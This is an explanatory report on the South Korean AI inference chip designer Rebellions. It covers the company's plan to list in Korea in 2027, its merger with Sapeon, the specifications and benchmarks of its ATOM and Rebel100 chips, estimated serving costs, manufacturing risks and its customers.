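# Rebellions' plan to list its shares in South Korea in 2027 and later in the United States

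## What Rebellions announced and what kind of company it is

Rebellions is a South Korean company that designs chips for running trained AI models. On 8 July 2026 its co-founder and chief executive, Park Sunghyun, told the news agency Reuters and the broadcaster CNBC that the company planned to list its shares in South Korea in the first or second quarter of 2027 and might list in the United States afterwards. Sharecast News' *Rebellions targets IPO in early 2027* (2026) reported remarks from both interviews. Park told Reuters that the company would have all its paperwork ready by the end of 2026, but that the final timing depended on market conditions, citing market volatility. He told CNBC that the company was preparing to list because "real revenue is now being generated."

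None of these plans was binding. The listing window was a conditional target. The paperwork date was closer to a commitment, since finishing documents depends mostly on the company and its advisers. The American listing was only an option. The iNews24 reporter 황 (2026) wrote in *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토* that Park had called the Korean market the current priority and had said that Rebellions could reach the US market later through American depositary receipts, which are US-traded certificates that represent shares of a foreign company. Park's model was SK Hynix, a memory-chip maker and Rebellions shareholder that listed in the United States two days after the interviews (Fortune, 2026). 황 added that both the Korean date and the American plan could change with the market.

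Park had grounds for caution. That same week Samsung Electronics confirmed a 19-fold surge in quarterly earnings, but its shares plunged because investors took profits. In late November, five weeks before the paperwork deadline, *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government* (Gordon, 2026) described a market skeptical of AI stocks and a wave of shelved data center offerings, so the condition Park had attached to the date still mattered.

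### What a public offering is for

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Before then, the shares belong to founders, employees and investors who bought them privately, and anyone who wants to sell has to find a buyer and negotiate a price.

When a company issues new shares in an IPO, it keeps the money from the sale, and its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller percentage of the company. Investors valued Rebellions at 3.4 trillion won in March 2026, according to The Korea Times. If a company worth that much sold 340 billion won of new shares, it would be worth 3.74 trillion won including the cash, and the new shareholders would own about 9 percent of it (340/3,740). Existing shareholders can also sell some of their own shares in the IPO, but the money from those sales goes to them rather than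 to the company.

The obvious motive for listing is to raise money, and a chip designer needs a lot of it because it pays engineers and a manufacturer long before customers pay for chips. Park has played this motive down, saying in Bloomberg's *Ex-Quant's AI Chip Startup Eyes 2025 IPO as Nvidia Fuels Demand* (2024) that the company had enough cash and that "an IPO is more than securing the money." A listing also gives early investors and employees a market in which to sell their shares. It requires the company to publish its accounts, which may reassure a customer who is deciding whether to build a data center around a small supplier's chips. But publishing accounts also makes a weak quarter public, and the share price reacts within minutes.

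Rebellions has also raised a lot of money since Park made that remark. Evertiq (2026), citing a company press release, reported that Rebellions had raised $650 million in the six months to March 2026, some of it from the National Growth Fund, a South Korean state-backed fund for strategic industries. With that money, the company can delay its listing if the market is bad, though how long it can wait depends on how fast it spends.

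### A designer of inference chips

Rebellions is a "fabless" company, which means it designs chips and pays another company to manufacture them. Its engineers design the circuits, test them in simulation and send the finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. They can't check whether the physical chip behaves as the simulation predicted until the foundry has made it. Samsung Electronics manufactures Rebellions' chips and has been an investor in the company since 2025.

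The arrangement spares Rebellions the cost of a factory, which a company of its size could not afford. It also leaves the company dependent on Samsung's production schedule, and a design error found after manufacture can delay a chip by months. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Rebellions was about to give Samsung the design of its next chip that October. Park expected to ship the chip to customers around June 2025, an optimistic schedule that allowed about eight months between finished design and sale.

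The chips are for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. During training, a developer feeds the model huge amounts of text or images and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions are good. Those numbers stay fixed during inference, when the model computes its reply one "token" at a time, usually a word or part of a word. A developer pays for a training run once, while the cost of inference grows with every question users ask.

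That difference shapes what customers want from a chip. Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Gordon that inference is "highly cost-sensitive", and Park told the same reporter that Rebellions claims only one hardware metric, "Tokens per second, per dollar, per watt." The metric divides a chip's speed by its price and by the power it draws. A chip that runs half as fast as a rival's, costs a third as much and uses half the power scores three times as high (0.5 divided by 1/3 and again by 1/2). This suits a challenger, which can score well without building the fastest chip. The metric leaves out the cost of adapting software to an unfamiliar chip, and it does not help a customer who needs the quickest possible reply.

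Most AI work today runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia leads. GPUs handle many kinds of parallel computation, including AI, while Rebellions makes neural processing units (NPUs), which are built for the arithmetic of neural networks (The Korea Times, 2024). This specialization should make NPUs cheaper and more power-efficient for that work. *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* (Wang, 2026) describes the company's bet that AI agents and paid AI services will shift infrastructure spending from training toward inference. That shift would not be enough for Rebellions, because GPUs run inference too. Buyers also have to decide that a specialized chip from a young company is worth the trouble of switching.

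### The founders and the merger with Sapeon

Park studied at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, earned a doctorate at MIT and worked at Intel, SpaceX and the bank Morgan Stanley before he returned to Korea. He started Rebellions in 2020. His co-founders included Oh Jin-wook, who had designed AI chips at IBM and became chief technology officer, and Kim Hyo-eun, who had developed deep-learning technology at a medical AI startup. Caproasia's *South Korea AI Chip Startup Rebellions Raised $400 Million* (2026) names a fourth founder, Shin Sung-ho. The company released two chips in its first three years: ION, for the finance industry, and ATOM, for data centers. ATOM went into mass production in 2024, by which time Rebellions had raised more than $225 million, according to the company's merger announcement, Rebellions (2024).

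The announcement concerned Sapeon Korea, a rival that began as a research team inside SK Telecom, the SK Group's mobile operator, and was spun off in 2016. Sapeon introduced what SK Telecom calls the country's first AI chip for data centers in 2020 and followed it with the X330 in November 2023. Rebellions and Sapeon were competing for the same customers with similar products, and both were far smaller than Nvidia.

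Rebellions and Sapeon announced their plan to merge on 12 June 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Subsidiary Sapion to Merge with Rebellion*, SK Telecom said the partners wanted a single national company to compete globally in AI infrastructure, and saw the next two to three years as a "golden time" for Korea to gain a foothold. That period ends between mid-2026 and mid-2027, so the planned Korean listing would fall near its end. A Rebellions official quoted in Daum's *Rebellions sets stage for merger with SKT subsidiary Sapeon* expected the merger to bring better technology and economies of scale. In the same article, a telecom industry insider suggested that it could help with an IPO. KT, a rival of SK Telecom that had invested 66.5 billion won in Rebellions, also supported the merger.

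Sapeon legally absorbed Rebellions when the two merged, but Rebellions took control in practice. SK Telecom's *SAPEON Korea and Rebellions Sign Definitive Merger Agreement* states that Sapeon Korea would be the surviving entity, but that the merged company would keep the name Rebellions and be led by Park and his team.

The terms also favored Rebellions. The partners agreed to value Rebellions' equity at 2.4 times Sapeon's, which gives Rebellions' owners about 71 percent of the combined company and Sapeon's owners about 29 percent. Bloomberg had reported earlier valuations of 880 billion won for Rebellions and 500 billion won for Sapeon, which would have given Rebellions' owners only 64 percent.

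SK Telecom, SK Hynix and the investment company SK Square together owned 84.5 percent of Sapeon, equivalent to roughly a quarter of the merged firm. In June SK Telecom had said that existing shareholders would not sell any stock in the merger, but by August the three companies had agreed to sell some so that Rebellions' founders would remain the largest shareholders. SK Telecom put the amount at 3 percent of the three companies' Sapeon shares, while Daum's *Rebellions, Sapeon merger agreement finalized* (2024) puts it at a combined 3 percent of the merged company, about four times as much.

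Rebellions (2024) announced on 2 December 2024 that it had completed its merger with Sapeon, and called the result Korea's first AI chip "unicorn", a private company worth more than $1 billion. The merger brought in Sapeon's engineers and shareholders, and also a legal dispute. The ZDNet Korea reporter 전 (2026) writes in *리벨리온, '초기 투자사' KB증권과 IPO 완주한다…한투는 결별* that a former chief technology officer of Sapeon, who founded another company, Dnotitia, is on trial with two colleagues there on charges of leaking Sapeon technology worth about 28 billion won. The brokerage Korea Investment & Securities was helping to prepare Rebellions' IPO when it also took on Dnotitia's. Because brokerages in that role see a client's core technology, accounts and business plans, Rebellions replaced Korea Investment & Securities with KB Securities, an early investor, and kept Samsung Securities as lead brokerage.

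### A target that has moved

The listing window that Park gave in July 2026 was at least the fourth. In June 2024 the chief financial officer, Shin Sungkyue, had already warned Bloomberg that the merger might change the timing. A year later, management spoke of listing after the funding round then under way, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Newsio's *Samsung backs South Korean AI chip startup Rebellions ahead of IPO* (2025). Digital Today, citing a TechCrunch report on the March 2026 funding round, said the IPO was planned for 2026, although the company's press release mentioned only "a future IPO".

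| Date of report | Target for the listing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | As soon as the second half of 2025 | Bloomberg |
| September 2024 | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Bloomberg |
| July 2025 | After the current funding round, no date | Newsio |
| March 2026 | During 2026 | Digital Today |
| July 2026 | First or second quarter of 2027 | Sharecast News |

Between September 2024 and July 2026, the target listing date moved back by a year to a year and a half. The listing therefore came only 4 to 10 months closer over those 22 months.

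Product timing probably explains part of the delay. In September 2024 Park said the listing date would depend on the company's "ramp-up" as well as the market, and he expected to ship the newest chip around June 2025. In July 2026 Wang reported that the Rebel100, the company's second-generation data center accelerator, would begin shipping in the second half of that year. The Korea Times reports that Rebellions chose not to list in 2026 because it wanted a stronger track record first. Regulators may also have contributed to the delay. An industry source told 전 in August that the authorities had become conservative about new listings and that Rebellions preferred to proceed carefully rather than rush.

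This history suggests that "the first half of 2027" is the company's estimate if the chip ships and the market holds up. The estimate has more support than the earlier ones. Rebellions has completed the merger, reports revenue and has set a date for its paperwork, and in August, after the change of brokerages, it was still aiming for the same window.

### From the announcement to the first trade

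Rebellions and its underwriters, the banks and brokerages that prepare an offering and sell the shares, first have to finish the documents. The company then applies to the Korea Exchange for a preliminary listing review, which it must pass before it can offer shares. Next it files a securities registration statement, which describes the business and its risks and gives a price band. In book building, the underwriters then ask large investors how many shares they would buy and at what price, and use the answers to settle the final price with the company. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Proposes Revised Rules under FSCMA for Introducing Preliminary Book Building* (2026) adds an optional earlier round, expected from 13 November 2026, in which underwriters can survey demand before the price band exists. After book building, investors subscribe and pay, and trading begins. The listing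 of Lablup, a Korean maker of AI infrastructure software, is a rough guide to how long this takes. Lablup applied for its review on 21 May 2026 and won approval about two months later, according to Edaily's *래블업, 코스닥 상장예심 승인…공모 절차 본격화* (2026). 조 (2026) reported in *래블업 “AI 인프라 풀스택 기술로 글로벌 시장 공략* that its first day of trading was due on 3 November, which is 166 days after the application. The comparison is rough because Lablup chose Kosdaq, the exchange's market for smaller and technology companies, whereas Rebellions prefers the main market, Kospi. At Lablup's pace, an application on 31 December 2026 would put Rebellions on the market in mid-June 2027, two weeks before Park's window closes, and a listing by the end of March would have needed an application by mid-October 2026.

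## Showing that the chips work and can be made in quantity

To list, Rebellions will have to persuade the exchange and investors that its chips work and that Samsung can make them in quantity. ATOM has been in production since 2024, but the company's growth depends on the much larger Rebel100. Rebellions promotes that chip's speed and running cost, both of which depend heavily on how quickly the chip can read its memory.

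### Why memory limits speed

A language model's internal numbers, called weights, are arranged in a stack of layers. When a user sends a question, the software splits it into tokens, and the chip runs all of them through the layers together in a stage called prefill. The chip uses each weight it fetches on every token of the question, so its arithmetic units stay busy and their speed limits how fast prefill runs.

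The chip then writes the answer, in a stage called decoding. It runs through all the model's layers to produce one token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next. For every token, it has to fetch the weights again from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, because its on-chip memory is far too small to hold them. Rebel100 has 256 MB of on-chip working memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026*, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB at one byte per weight. For a single user, the chip does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

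This gives a simple upper limit for one request:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Rebellions' product page, *Rebel100*, lists a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes (4,800 GB) per second. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, that bandwidth limits output to 4,800 ÷ 70, or about 69 tokens per second, in FP8, which stores each number in one byte. In FP16, which uses two bytes, the limit is about 34. Some systems can beat this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass. Prefill is much quicker. A 2,048-token question needs about 287 trillion operations, which Rebel100 could do in 0.14 seconds at its peak rate, whereas an answer of the same length would take at least 30 seconds.

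Serving many users together changes the result, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. Each request still adds some reading of its own. The chip saves intermediate results for earlier tokens in a "KV cache" so that it does not have to recompute them, and it reads that cache again for every new token. For Llama 3.3 70B the cache holds 163,840 numbers per token of text, so a request with 2,048 tokens in and 2,048 out averages about 0.5 GB in FP8. The limits for one Rebel100 are then:

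| Requests served together | GB read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 | 68 | 68 |
| 32 | 86 | 56 | 1,780 |
| 100 | 120 | 40 | 3,990 |

With 32 users, Rebel100 produces 26 times as much text as with one, and each user loses less than a fifth of the speed. Memory limits how many users it can serve at once. After loading the weights, the chip has 74 GB left, enough for about 110 full-length conversations. Even if more fitted, arithmetic would not become the bottleneck, because each added conversation of this length needs about 0.10 milliseconds of reading from memory per step and only about 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic.

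Real systems fall short of these limits, and operators rarely run them at maximum output. Vultr, a cloud provider, tested Nvidia's B200 and found that the best batch size, the number of requests served together, was one-eighth as large when answers had to arrive on time as when only total output counted. Vultr recommends a batch size of 32 to 64 for interactive use. Buyers can therefore learn very little from a speed figure given without a batch size.

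The formula uses the bytes a chip reads, which can be far fewer than the bytes it stores. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, Rebellions demonstrated Qwen3 235B, a "mixture of experts" model that uses only about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token. In FP8, generating one user's token requires reading about 22 GB, but storing the full model takes at least two Rebel100s. Batching helps less at first, because different users' tokens use different weights.

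### ATOM and Rebel100

Rebellions designed ATOM for fast responses. Joshi's *Rebellions Optimizes Chip For Latency* described the chip's target market as high-frequency trading, where a firm profits by reacting before its rivals. Samsung makes the chip on a 5-nanometer process, and it has eight processing engines, according to Rebellions. *ATOMUS* (2023), the company's paper for the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), gives the chip's peak rates as 32 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) and 128 trillion on 8-bit integers.

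The ATOM chip's memory is its weak point for language models. Rebellions' *ATOM Product Brief* (2023) lists 16 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 256 GB per second, and a configurable power limit of 60 to 150 watts. Llama 3.3 70B is too large for one chip. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits but could produce at most 32 tokens per second for a single user.

Rebel100, formerly called REBEL-Quad, has 9 times ATOM's memory, almost 19 times its bandwidth and 32 times its FP16 speed, with 4 times the maximum power consumption. It joins four identical chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together in one package. According to Tom's Hardware, each has an area of 320 square millimeters and a 36 GB stack of HBM3E memory, for a total of 144 GB. Samsung manufactures the chiplets on SF4X, a version of its 4-nanometer process. It then uses a packaging method called I-CubeS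 to mount them and the memory on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

The chiplets communicate through UCIe-Advanced, an industry standard for such links, with a delay of about 11 nanoseconds. Each chiplet can read memory attached to the others, so software can treat the package as one processor. According to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), each chiplet has three of these links and uses two. Rebellions intends the third for add-on chiplets that would connect many packages over a network. It planned to send the first add-on chiplet's design to the foundry by the end of March 2026.

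Rebellions' white paper *Peta-Scale SoC for Massive AI Serving* (2025) describes an arithmetic unit that handles FP8, FP16 and the more precise FP32, where older designs had a separate block for each format. The company says this provides 2.8 times as much computing power per unit of area. The peak rates are about 2,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and half that in FP16.

The package can draw up to 600 watts, but Tom's Hardware reports that demand can briefly reach twice that when many cores start at once. Such a surge makes the voltage dip, so Rebellions staggers the cores' start times and has added four capacitor dies to the package to smooth the supply.

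Customers can buy the chip inside larger systems. Rebellions' *RebelServer* (2026) describes a server with eight Rebel100 cards and two AMD processors. The server draws at most 7 kilowatts, and usually 4 to 6. Rebellions' *RebelRack* (2026) describes a rack of four of these servers, with 32 cards, 4.61 TB of HBM and a maximum draw of 28 kilowatts. Air cooling is enough for the rack, so a customer can install it in an older data center without adding pipes for liquid cooling.

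### The measured results

ATOM has the stronger test record. According to Business Wire (2023), Rebellions was one of 25 organizations that submitted results to the April 2023 round of MLPerf, a peer-reviewed set of AI benchmarks. Rebellions' *ATOM Performance* compares the official results for single-stream latency, the time a chip takes per request when it handles one at a time.

| Chip | ResNet50, image recognition | BERT-Large, text analysis |
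|---|---|---|
| Rebellions ATOM | 0.239 ms | 4.297 ms |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI100 | 0.336 ms | 7.547 ms |
| Nvidia A2 | 0.713 ms | 8.506 ms |
| Nvidia T4 | 0.818 ms | 6.093 ms |

ATOM was the fastest of the four on both tasks. But the A2 and T4 were low-power Nvidia cards, and the T4 was already more than four years old. Neither model generates text, so the decoding limit described above didn't affect either test. The results are good evidence that Rebellions' engineers can design a working chip, but they don't show much about Rebel100.

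The best outside evidence that Rebel100 works is a demonstration at Hot Chips in August 2025. ServeTheHome's *Rebellions REBEL-Quad UCIe and 144GB HBM3E Accelerator at Hot Chips 2025* reported that the chip was running Llama 3.3 70B on a development board at an average of 35.5 milliseconds per token, or 28 tokens per second. The article gave no batch size or number format, but the demonstration did show working silicon, which many AI chip startups never do.

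At ISSCC in February 2026, Rebellions claimed 56.8 tokens per second on the same model, with a batch size of one and about 2,000 input and 2,000 output tokens. Tom's Hardware noted that the figure came from the vendor. This speed is almost exactly twice that of the demonstration. A change from FP16 to FP8 would produce such a gain, but better software could also explain it.

Generating 56.8 tokens per second on one chip in FP8 would require reading almost 4 TB per second, or 83 percent of the advertised bandwidth, which is plausible for a well-tuned system. But Rebellions' product page lists an "effective bandwidth" of 2.7 TB per second, which would limit the speed to 39 tokens per second. The lower figure may describe only part of the memory system, since Tom's Hardware reports up to 2.6 TB per second for each of the units that move data. Or the test may have used more than one chip.

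Rebellions' boldest claim, in its brochure *Rebel100* (2025), is that the chip runs Llama 3.3 70B with about 1.6 times the throughput of Nvidia's H200 at half the power, and so produces 3.2 times as many tokens per watt. The test used FP8, 2,048 input and 2,048 output tokens, and a model split across two chips. The brochure omits the batch size, and its small print describes the data as internal estimates and tests "under optimized settings", with GPU figures from public data or third parties.

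The two chips have the same memory bandwidth, so the formula gives them the same limit for a single user. A 1.6-fold lead would have to come from better use of that bandwidth or from different settings. The power claim also needs explaining. The chips' maximum ratings are 600 and 700 watts, and at those ratings 1.6 times the throughput would mean 1.9 times as many tokens per watt, not the claimed 3.2.

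### Against Nvidia's current chips

Nvidia announced the H200 in 2023 and has since announced newer chips. vLLM's *SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX* lists the B200, from the next generation, with 192 GB of memory and 8 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Its successor, the B300, has about 288 GB, based on Lenovo's *Technical specifications* for a tray of four. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a rack of 72 chips from the generation after that, with a total of 20.7 TB of memory and up to 1,580 TB per second of bandwidth.

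| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Limit for one user, Llama 3.3 70B in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel100 | 144 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 tokens/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 114 tokens/s |
| Nvidia Rubin (1/72 of the rack) | 288 GB | 21.9 TB/s | 313 tokens/s |

The gap widens if the customer accepts lower numerical precision. The B200 supports FP4, which halves the bytes per number again and would raise its limit to 229 tokens per second. Rebellions lists speeds for Rebel100 only in FP8 and FP16, although its researchers have published work on four-bit formats.

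Nvidia's measured speeds can't be compared directly with Rebellions' test results. In May 2026 Nvidia listed results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model than the one Rebellions tested, with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Four B300s working on a single request in FP4 produced 139 tokens per second. Eight H200s handling four requests in FP8 produced 61 tokens per second for each user. A fair comparison would require running the same model on Rebel100 with the same settings.

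Power efficiency is Rebellions' main selling point, but Nvidia's newer hardware is a problem here too. The Vera Rubin rack has about ten times the memory bandwidth of a RebelRack, so the RebelRack would move more data per watt only if Nvidia's rack drew more than 288 kilowatts. Nvidia's rack needs liquid cooling, which leaves the RebelRack with an advantage in older buildings. Elsewhere, Rebellions probably has to win customers on price.

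### Turning Park's measure into a cost

Park's preferred metric is tokens per second, per dollar, per watt. A data center operator ultimately cares about the cost per token, which is the total cost of hardware and electricity divided by the number of tokens produced. Rebellions does not list a price in its server brochure, so the following calculation for one RebelServer running Llama 3.3 70B depends on assumptions.

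| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Server price | $200,000 | Assumption |
| Working life | 4 years | Assumption |
| Output when busy | 8,000 tokens/s | Assumption: 1,000 per card, against a limit of 1,780 with 32 users |
| Share of time busy | 50% | Assumption |
| Average power | 5 kW | Middle of Rebellions' practical range |
| Extra power for cooling | 30% | Assumption |
| Electricity price | $0.10 per kWh | Assumption |

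Over four years the server would produce about 505 billion tokens. The hardware would cost $0.40 per million tokens and the electricity less than $0.05, for a total of about $0.44. This total excludes the cost of staff, buildings and networking.

Park's metric gives power and price equal weight, although electricity is only a tenth of the total cost here, so it overrates chips that save power but are expensive to buy. A rival server with the same output, half the price and twice the power use would tie on the metric, but its tokens would cost $0.29 per million, about a third less.

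It makes more sense where electricity is scarce. An operator that can't get a larger grid connection wants the most tokens from its fixed power supply, and might pay extra for an efficient chip. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) avoids the problem by reporting cost per million tokens and tokens per megawatt separately. The benchmark launched with Nvidia and AMD systems and included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so an entry for Rebel100 would be a good test of Park's claim.

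The cost also depends on how busy the server is. At 25 percent utilization, it doubles to $0.88, so an operator that can't keep the server busy loses more than it would likely save on power.

### Yield, memory and software

Even a well-designed chip can be hard to manufacture. A foundry makes many dies on each wafer of silicon, and a speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern can ruin one. The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger. A standard approximation of the yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 53 percent of Rebel100's 320-square-millimeter dies would work. If Rebellions had used two dies of twice the size, only 28 percent would. Tom's Hardware considers the smaller dies a sensible choice, especially for Samsung's process, but says Rebel100 uses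 considerably more silicon than the H200 for similar performance.

Assembly causes further losses. Each package holds four compute dies, four memory stacks and four capacitor dies. Assuming Samsung attaches each piece successfully 99 percent of the time, about 11 percent of packages would fail, and each failure could waste good dies and expensive memory. I-CubeS also has a short track record. Ahmad and colleagues count only five confirmed users, including Rebellions, and none of the leading AI accelerators depends on it. Nvidia used it for a small number of H200s when its usual packaging was in short supply.

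Working with Samsung has advantages for a small company. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom take up most of the capacity at TSMC, the largest foundry. Ahmad and colleagues think Samsung may have offered a steep discount for buying manufacturing and packaging together. They also suggest it may have made access to its HBM conditional on using I-CubeS. Memory was part of the arrangement from the start, when Rebellions (2023) announced that Samsung would both manufacture the chip and supply its HBM3E.

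This leaves one company responsible for the silicon, the memory and the packaging. A hundred RebelRacks would need 3,200 working packages and therefore 12,800 memory stacks. Under the yield assumptions above, they would need only about 150 wafers, a very small order for a foundry, so memory looks like the more likely bottleneck. Samsung is also trying to sell HBM4, the next generation of memory, to Nvidia, and may have little reason to favor a small buyer of the older type. Gordon lists SK Hynix's memory among the resources Korea is directing toward Rebellions. SK Hynix could be a second supplier, but Rebellions would have to retest the package with the different stacks.

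Whether customers buy a second rack may depend on the software. It translates a model into instructions for the chip, groups users' requests and manages the KV cache. Poor software can waste much of the bandwidth the customer has paid for. Most developers already have tools that work on Nvidia's GPUs. Rebellions supports two of the most popular, PyTorch and the inference engine vLLM, so that customers can keep most of their code. Red Hat also offers its OpenShift AI platform on Rebellions' chips. Nvidia's software keeps improving, so a lead measured in 2025 may not last.

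On 30 June 2026 Rebellions (2026) announced that it had acquired SqueezeBits, a Korean company that specializes in efficient inference. Wowtale (2026) reports that the two had worked together since 2024 on software for Rebellions' chips and on model compression, and had built up a Korean community of vLLM developers. If SqueezeBits can compress a model's weights to half as many bytes without making its answers noticeably worse, the bandwidth limit for a single user nearly doubles on the same chip. The purchase brings in people who already know the hardware, but measuring how much they add will require benchmarks from before and after.

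### Whether Rebel100 has shipped

Rebellions has missed its production dates before. Joshi reported that ATOM would reach production in the second half of 2023, but Rebellions (2024) said mass production was still due in the first half of 2024. TrendForce's *Rebellions Accelerates Next-Gen AI Chip Production, Featuring Four Samsung HBM3e* (2024) reported that in August 2024 the company dropped a planned single-chiplet version of its next chip and aimed to mass-produce the four-chiplet version by the end of that year. A year later, it was showing the chip on a development board. Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Rebellions Gets Funds at $1.4 Billion Value* (2025) reported that the company had raised $250 million partly to mass-produce its chip, and Evertiq reported that the March 2026 round was again meant to pay for "scaled production".

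Rebellions' RebelServer brochure, from March 2026, mentions hundreds of racks in use by businesses and governments, and its RebelRack brochure repeats the number in June. Neither specifies which chip is in the racks, but most probably contain ATOM, because Wang reported in late July that Rebel100 shipments had yet to begin. The racks are still useful evidence that Rebellions can deliver and support equipment at that scale.

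The most recent sign of Rebel100 deliveries is an agreement with ai&, a Japanese company that runs inference services. Kwon (2026) reported on 16 September, in *리벨리온, 日 ai&와 맞손…도쿄 데이터센터에 '리벨랙' 100대 이상 공급 추진*, that ai& would install a first batch of RebelRacks in Tokyo and planned to expand to 100 or more. Those racks had not yet been delivered, so it remains unconfirmed whether Rebel100 shipped in volume in the second half of 2026, as Rebellions had planned. A delivery count from Rebellions would help, but a statement from ai& that its racks are serving paying users would be stronger evidence.

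## Turning trials into revenue that investors will credit

Rebellions had revenue of 32 billion won (about $22 million) in 2025, as Nam reported in *Korean NPU makers seek track records ahead of potential IPOs* (2026). That was more than three times the combined revenue of two Korean rivals, FuriosaAI (5.7 billion won) and DeepX (3.3 billion won), according to ETNews' *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* (2026). Rebellions' revenue is still very small for a company that investors value in the trillions of won.

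### Revenue, losses and cash

Neither article gives Rebellions' operating loss, net loss or cash. Investors have to get those figures from the company's audited accounts in DART, the online disclosure system of Korea's Financial Supervisory Service. The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of making and selling products, paying staff and developing new chips exceed revenue. The net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial items, and those changes can be much larger than the operating loss.

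Rebellions will not have audited results for 2026 until early 2027. Park said in July that real revenue was coming in, but 이's report of the remark in *리벨리온 CEO “내년 상반기 코스피 등판 목표⋯美 상장도 저울질* (2026) gives no amount. The merger with Sapeon also complicates comparisons with earlier years. Rebellions completed it in December 2024, so its 2024 accounts probably include only a month of Sapeon's business. If so, some of the growth in 2025 came from the merger.

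Costs are likely to rise before Rebel100 brings in much money. When Rebellions raised 640 billion won in March 2026, it planned to double the size of its organization, according to *리벨리온, 6400억 투자 유치...기업가치 3.4조* (전, 2026). That money alone would last a little over four years if the company used up 150 billion won a year, and about two years at 300 billion. Both rates are assumptions. The actual rate, which the cash flow statement will show, determines how long Rebellions could put off a listing.

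The net loss may look alarming because of an accounting change unrelated to sales. Korean venture investors often buy redeemable convertible preferred shares, which the holder can exchange for ordinary shares or, under certain conditions, hand back for cash. Unlisted Korean companies that use the domestic accounting standard treat these shares as equity. A company that wants to list has to switch to K-IFRS, the Korean version of the international standards, which generally requires it to book the shares at least partly as a liability if holders can demand repayment, or if the conversion price drops when the company later sells shares more cheaply.

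The company may then have to revalue that liability every year. When its shares become more valuable, the liability grows, and the company records the increase as a loss. Suppose a startup sold preferred shares for 100 billion won and they are worth 250 billion won a year later. If it also had an operating loss of 50 billion won, its net loss would be 200 billion won (50 + 150), although it paid out no cash for the extra 150 billion. When the holders convert their shares, usually around the time of the IPO, the liability becomes equity and these losses stop.

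Whether this applies to Rebellions depends on the terms of its preferred shares and on which accounting standard it used each year, but the effect could be large. Investors valued the company at $1.4 billion, or about 2 trillion won, in September 2025 and at 3.4 trillion won in March 2026. If the second figure includes the 640 billion won of new cash, the existing shares gained nearly 40 percent in six months. Every 100 billion won of preferred shares that Rebellions had to revalue would then have added almost 40 billion won to its net losses, more than its 2025 revenue. This would appear in its accounts as a large valuation loss on derivatives or financial liabilities, between the operating loss and the net loss. Excluding it gives a fairer picture of the business but does not reduce the operating loss.

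### The customers and what they have agreed to

| Customer | Product | Reported volume | Status | Tie to Rebellions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | ATOM-Max | Four services, 14 million tasks a day | In commercial use | Shareholder |
| SK Telecom | Rebel chips | Undecided in August 2026 | Supply planned | Shareholder |
| SK Telecom, with Nvidia | Rebel R200, a future chip | None | Agreement in principle | Shareholder |
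| KT Cloud | ATOM | None | In commercial use | Parent company KT is a shareholder |
| KB Financial | Rebellions NPUs | Unclear | Cooperation announced | KB Securities is an investor and underwriter |
| South Gyeongsang Province and Ulsan | ATOM-Max servers | None | Supply announced | Public bodies |
| ai&, Tokyo | RebelRack | A first batch, then 100 racks or more | First batch agreed, expansion planned | None apparent |

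SK Telecom is Rebellions' best-documented customer. It first used ATOM-Max, a larger product in the ATOM line, in December 2025, for a feature that infers from phone calls how the two speakers know each other. It added more uses from June 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *리벨리온 AI칩, SKT 서비스 4곳에 확대…하루 1400만건 처리*. Rebellions' chips now write one-line call summaries, turn text into speech, organize notes and searches for customer service staff, and detect scam messages. Wang (2026), in *Rebellions chips process over 4 billion tokens a day for SK Telecom*, also describes the four services as commercial.

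This is real use by customers, but the hardware behind it may be modest. Four billion tokens a day is about 46,000 per second. Under the previous section's assumptions, a RebelServer handles 8,000 tokens per second when busy and is busy half the time, so about a dozen servers could handle the load. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million, or 3.4 billion won, about a tenth of Rebellions' 2025 revenue. SK Telecom uses the older and slower ATOM-Max, so it needs more machines, presumably at lower prices, and it also needs spare capacity for busy hours. Even so, the token count is better evidence of the chips' reliability than of large revenue.

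Larger sales depend on the newer chip, Rebel. SK Telecom planned to take Rebel chips, with delivery expected in October 2026, but the two companies were still negotiating the volume in August, according to 전 (2026), in *리벨리온, SK텔레콤에 K-NPU '리벨' 칩 공급..."물량은 미정*. People in the industry expected SK Telecom to buy a substantial amount, but investors can't forecast revenue from that, because the order could be for 50 chips or 5,000. Rebellions has also run A.X K1, SK Telecom's very large language model, on one of its own servers, as Nam reports, but this was a technical demonstration that didn't commit SK Telecom to buying chips.

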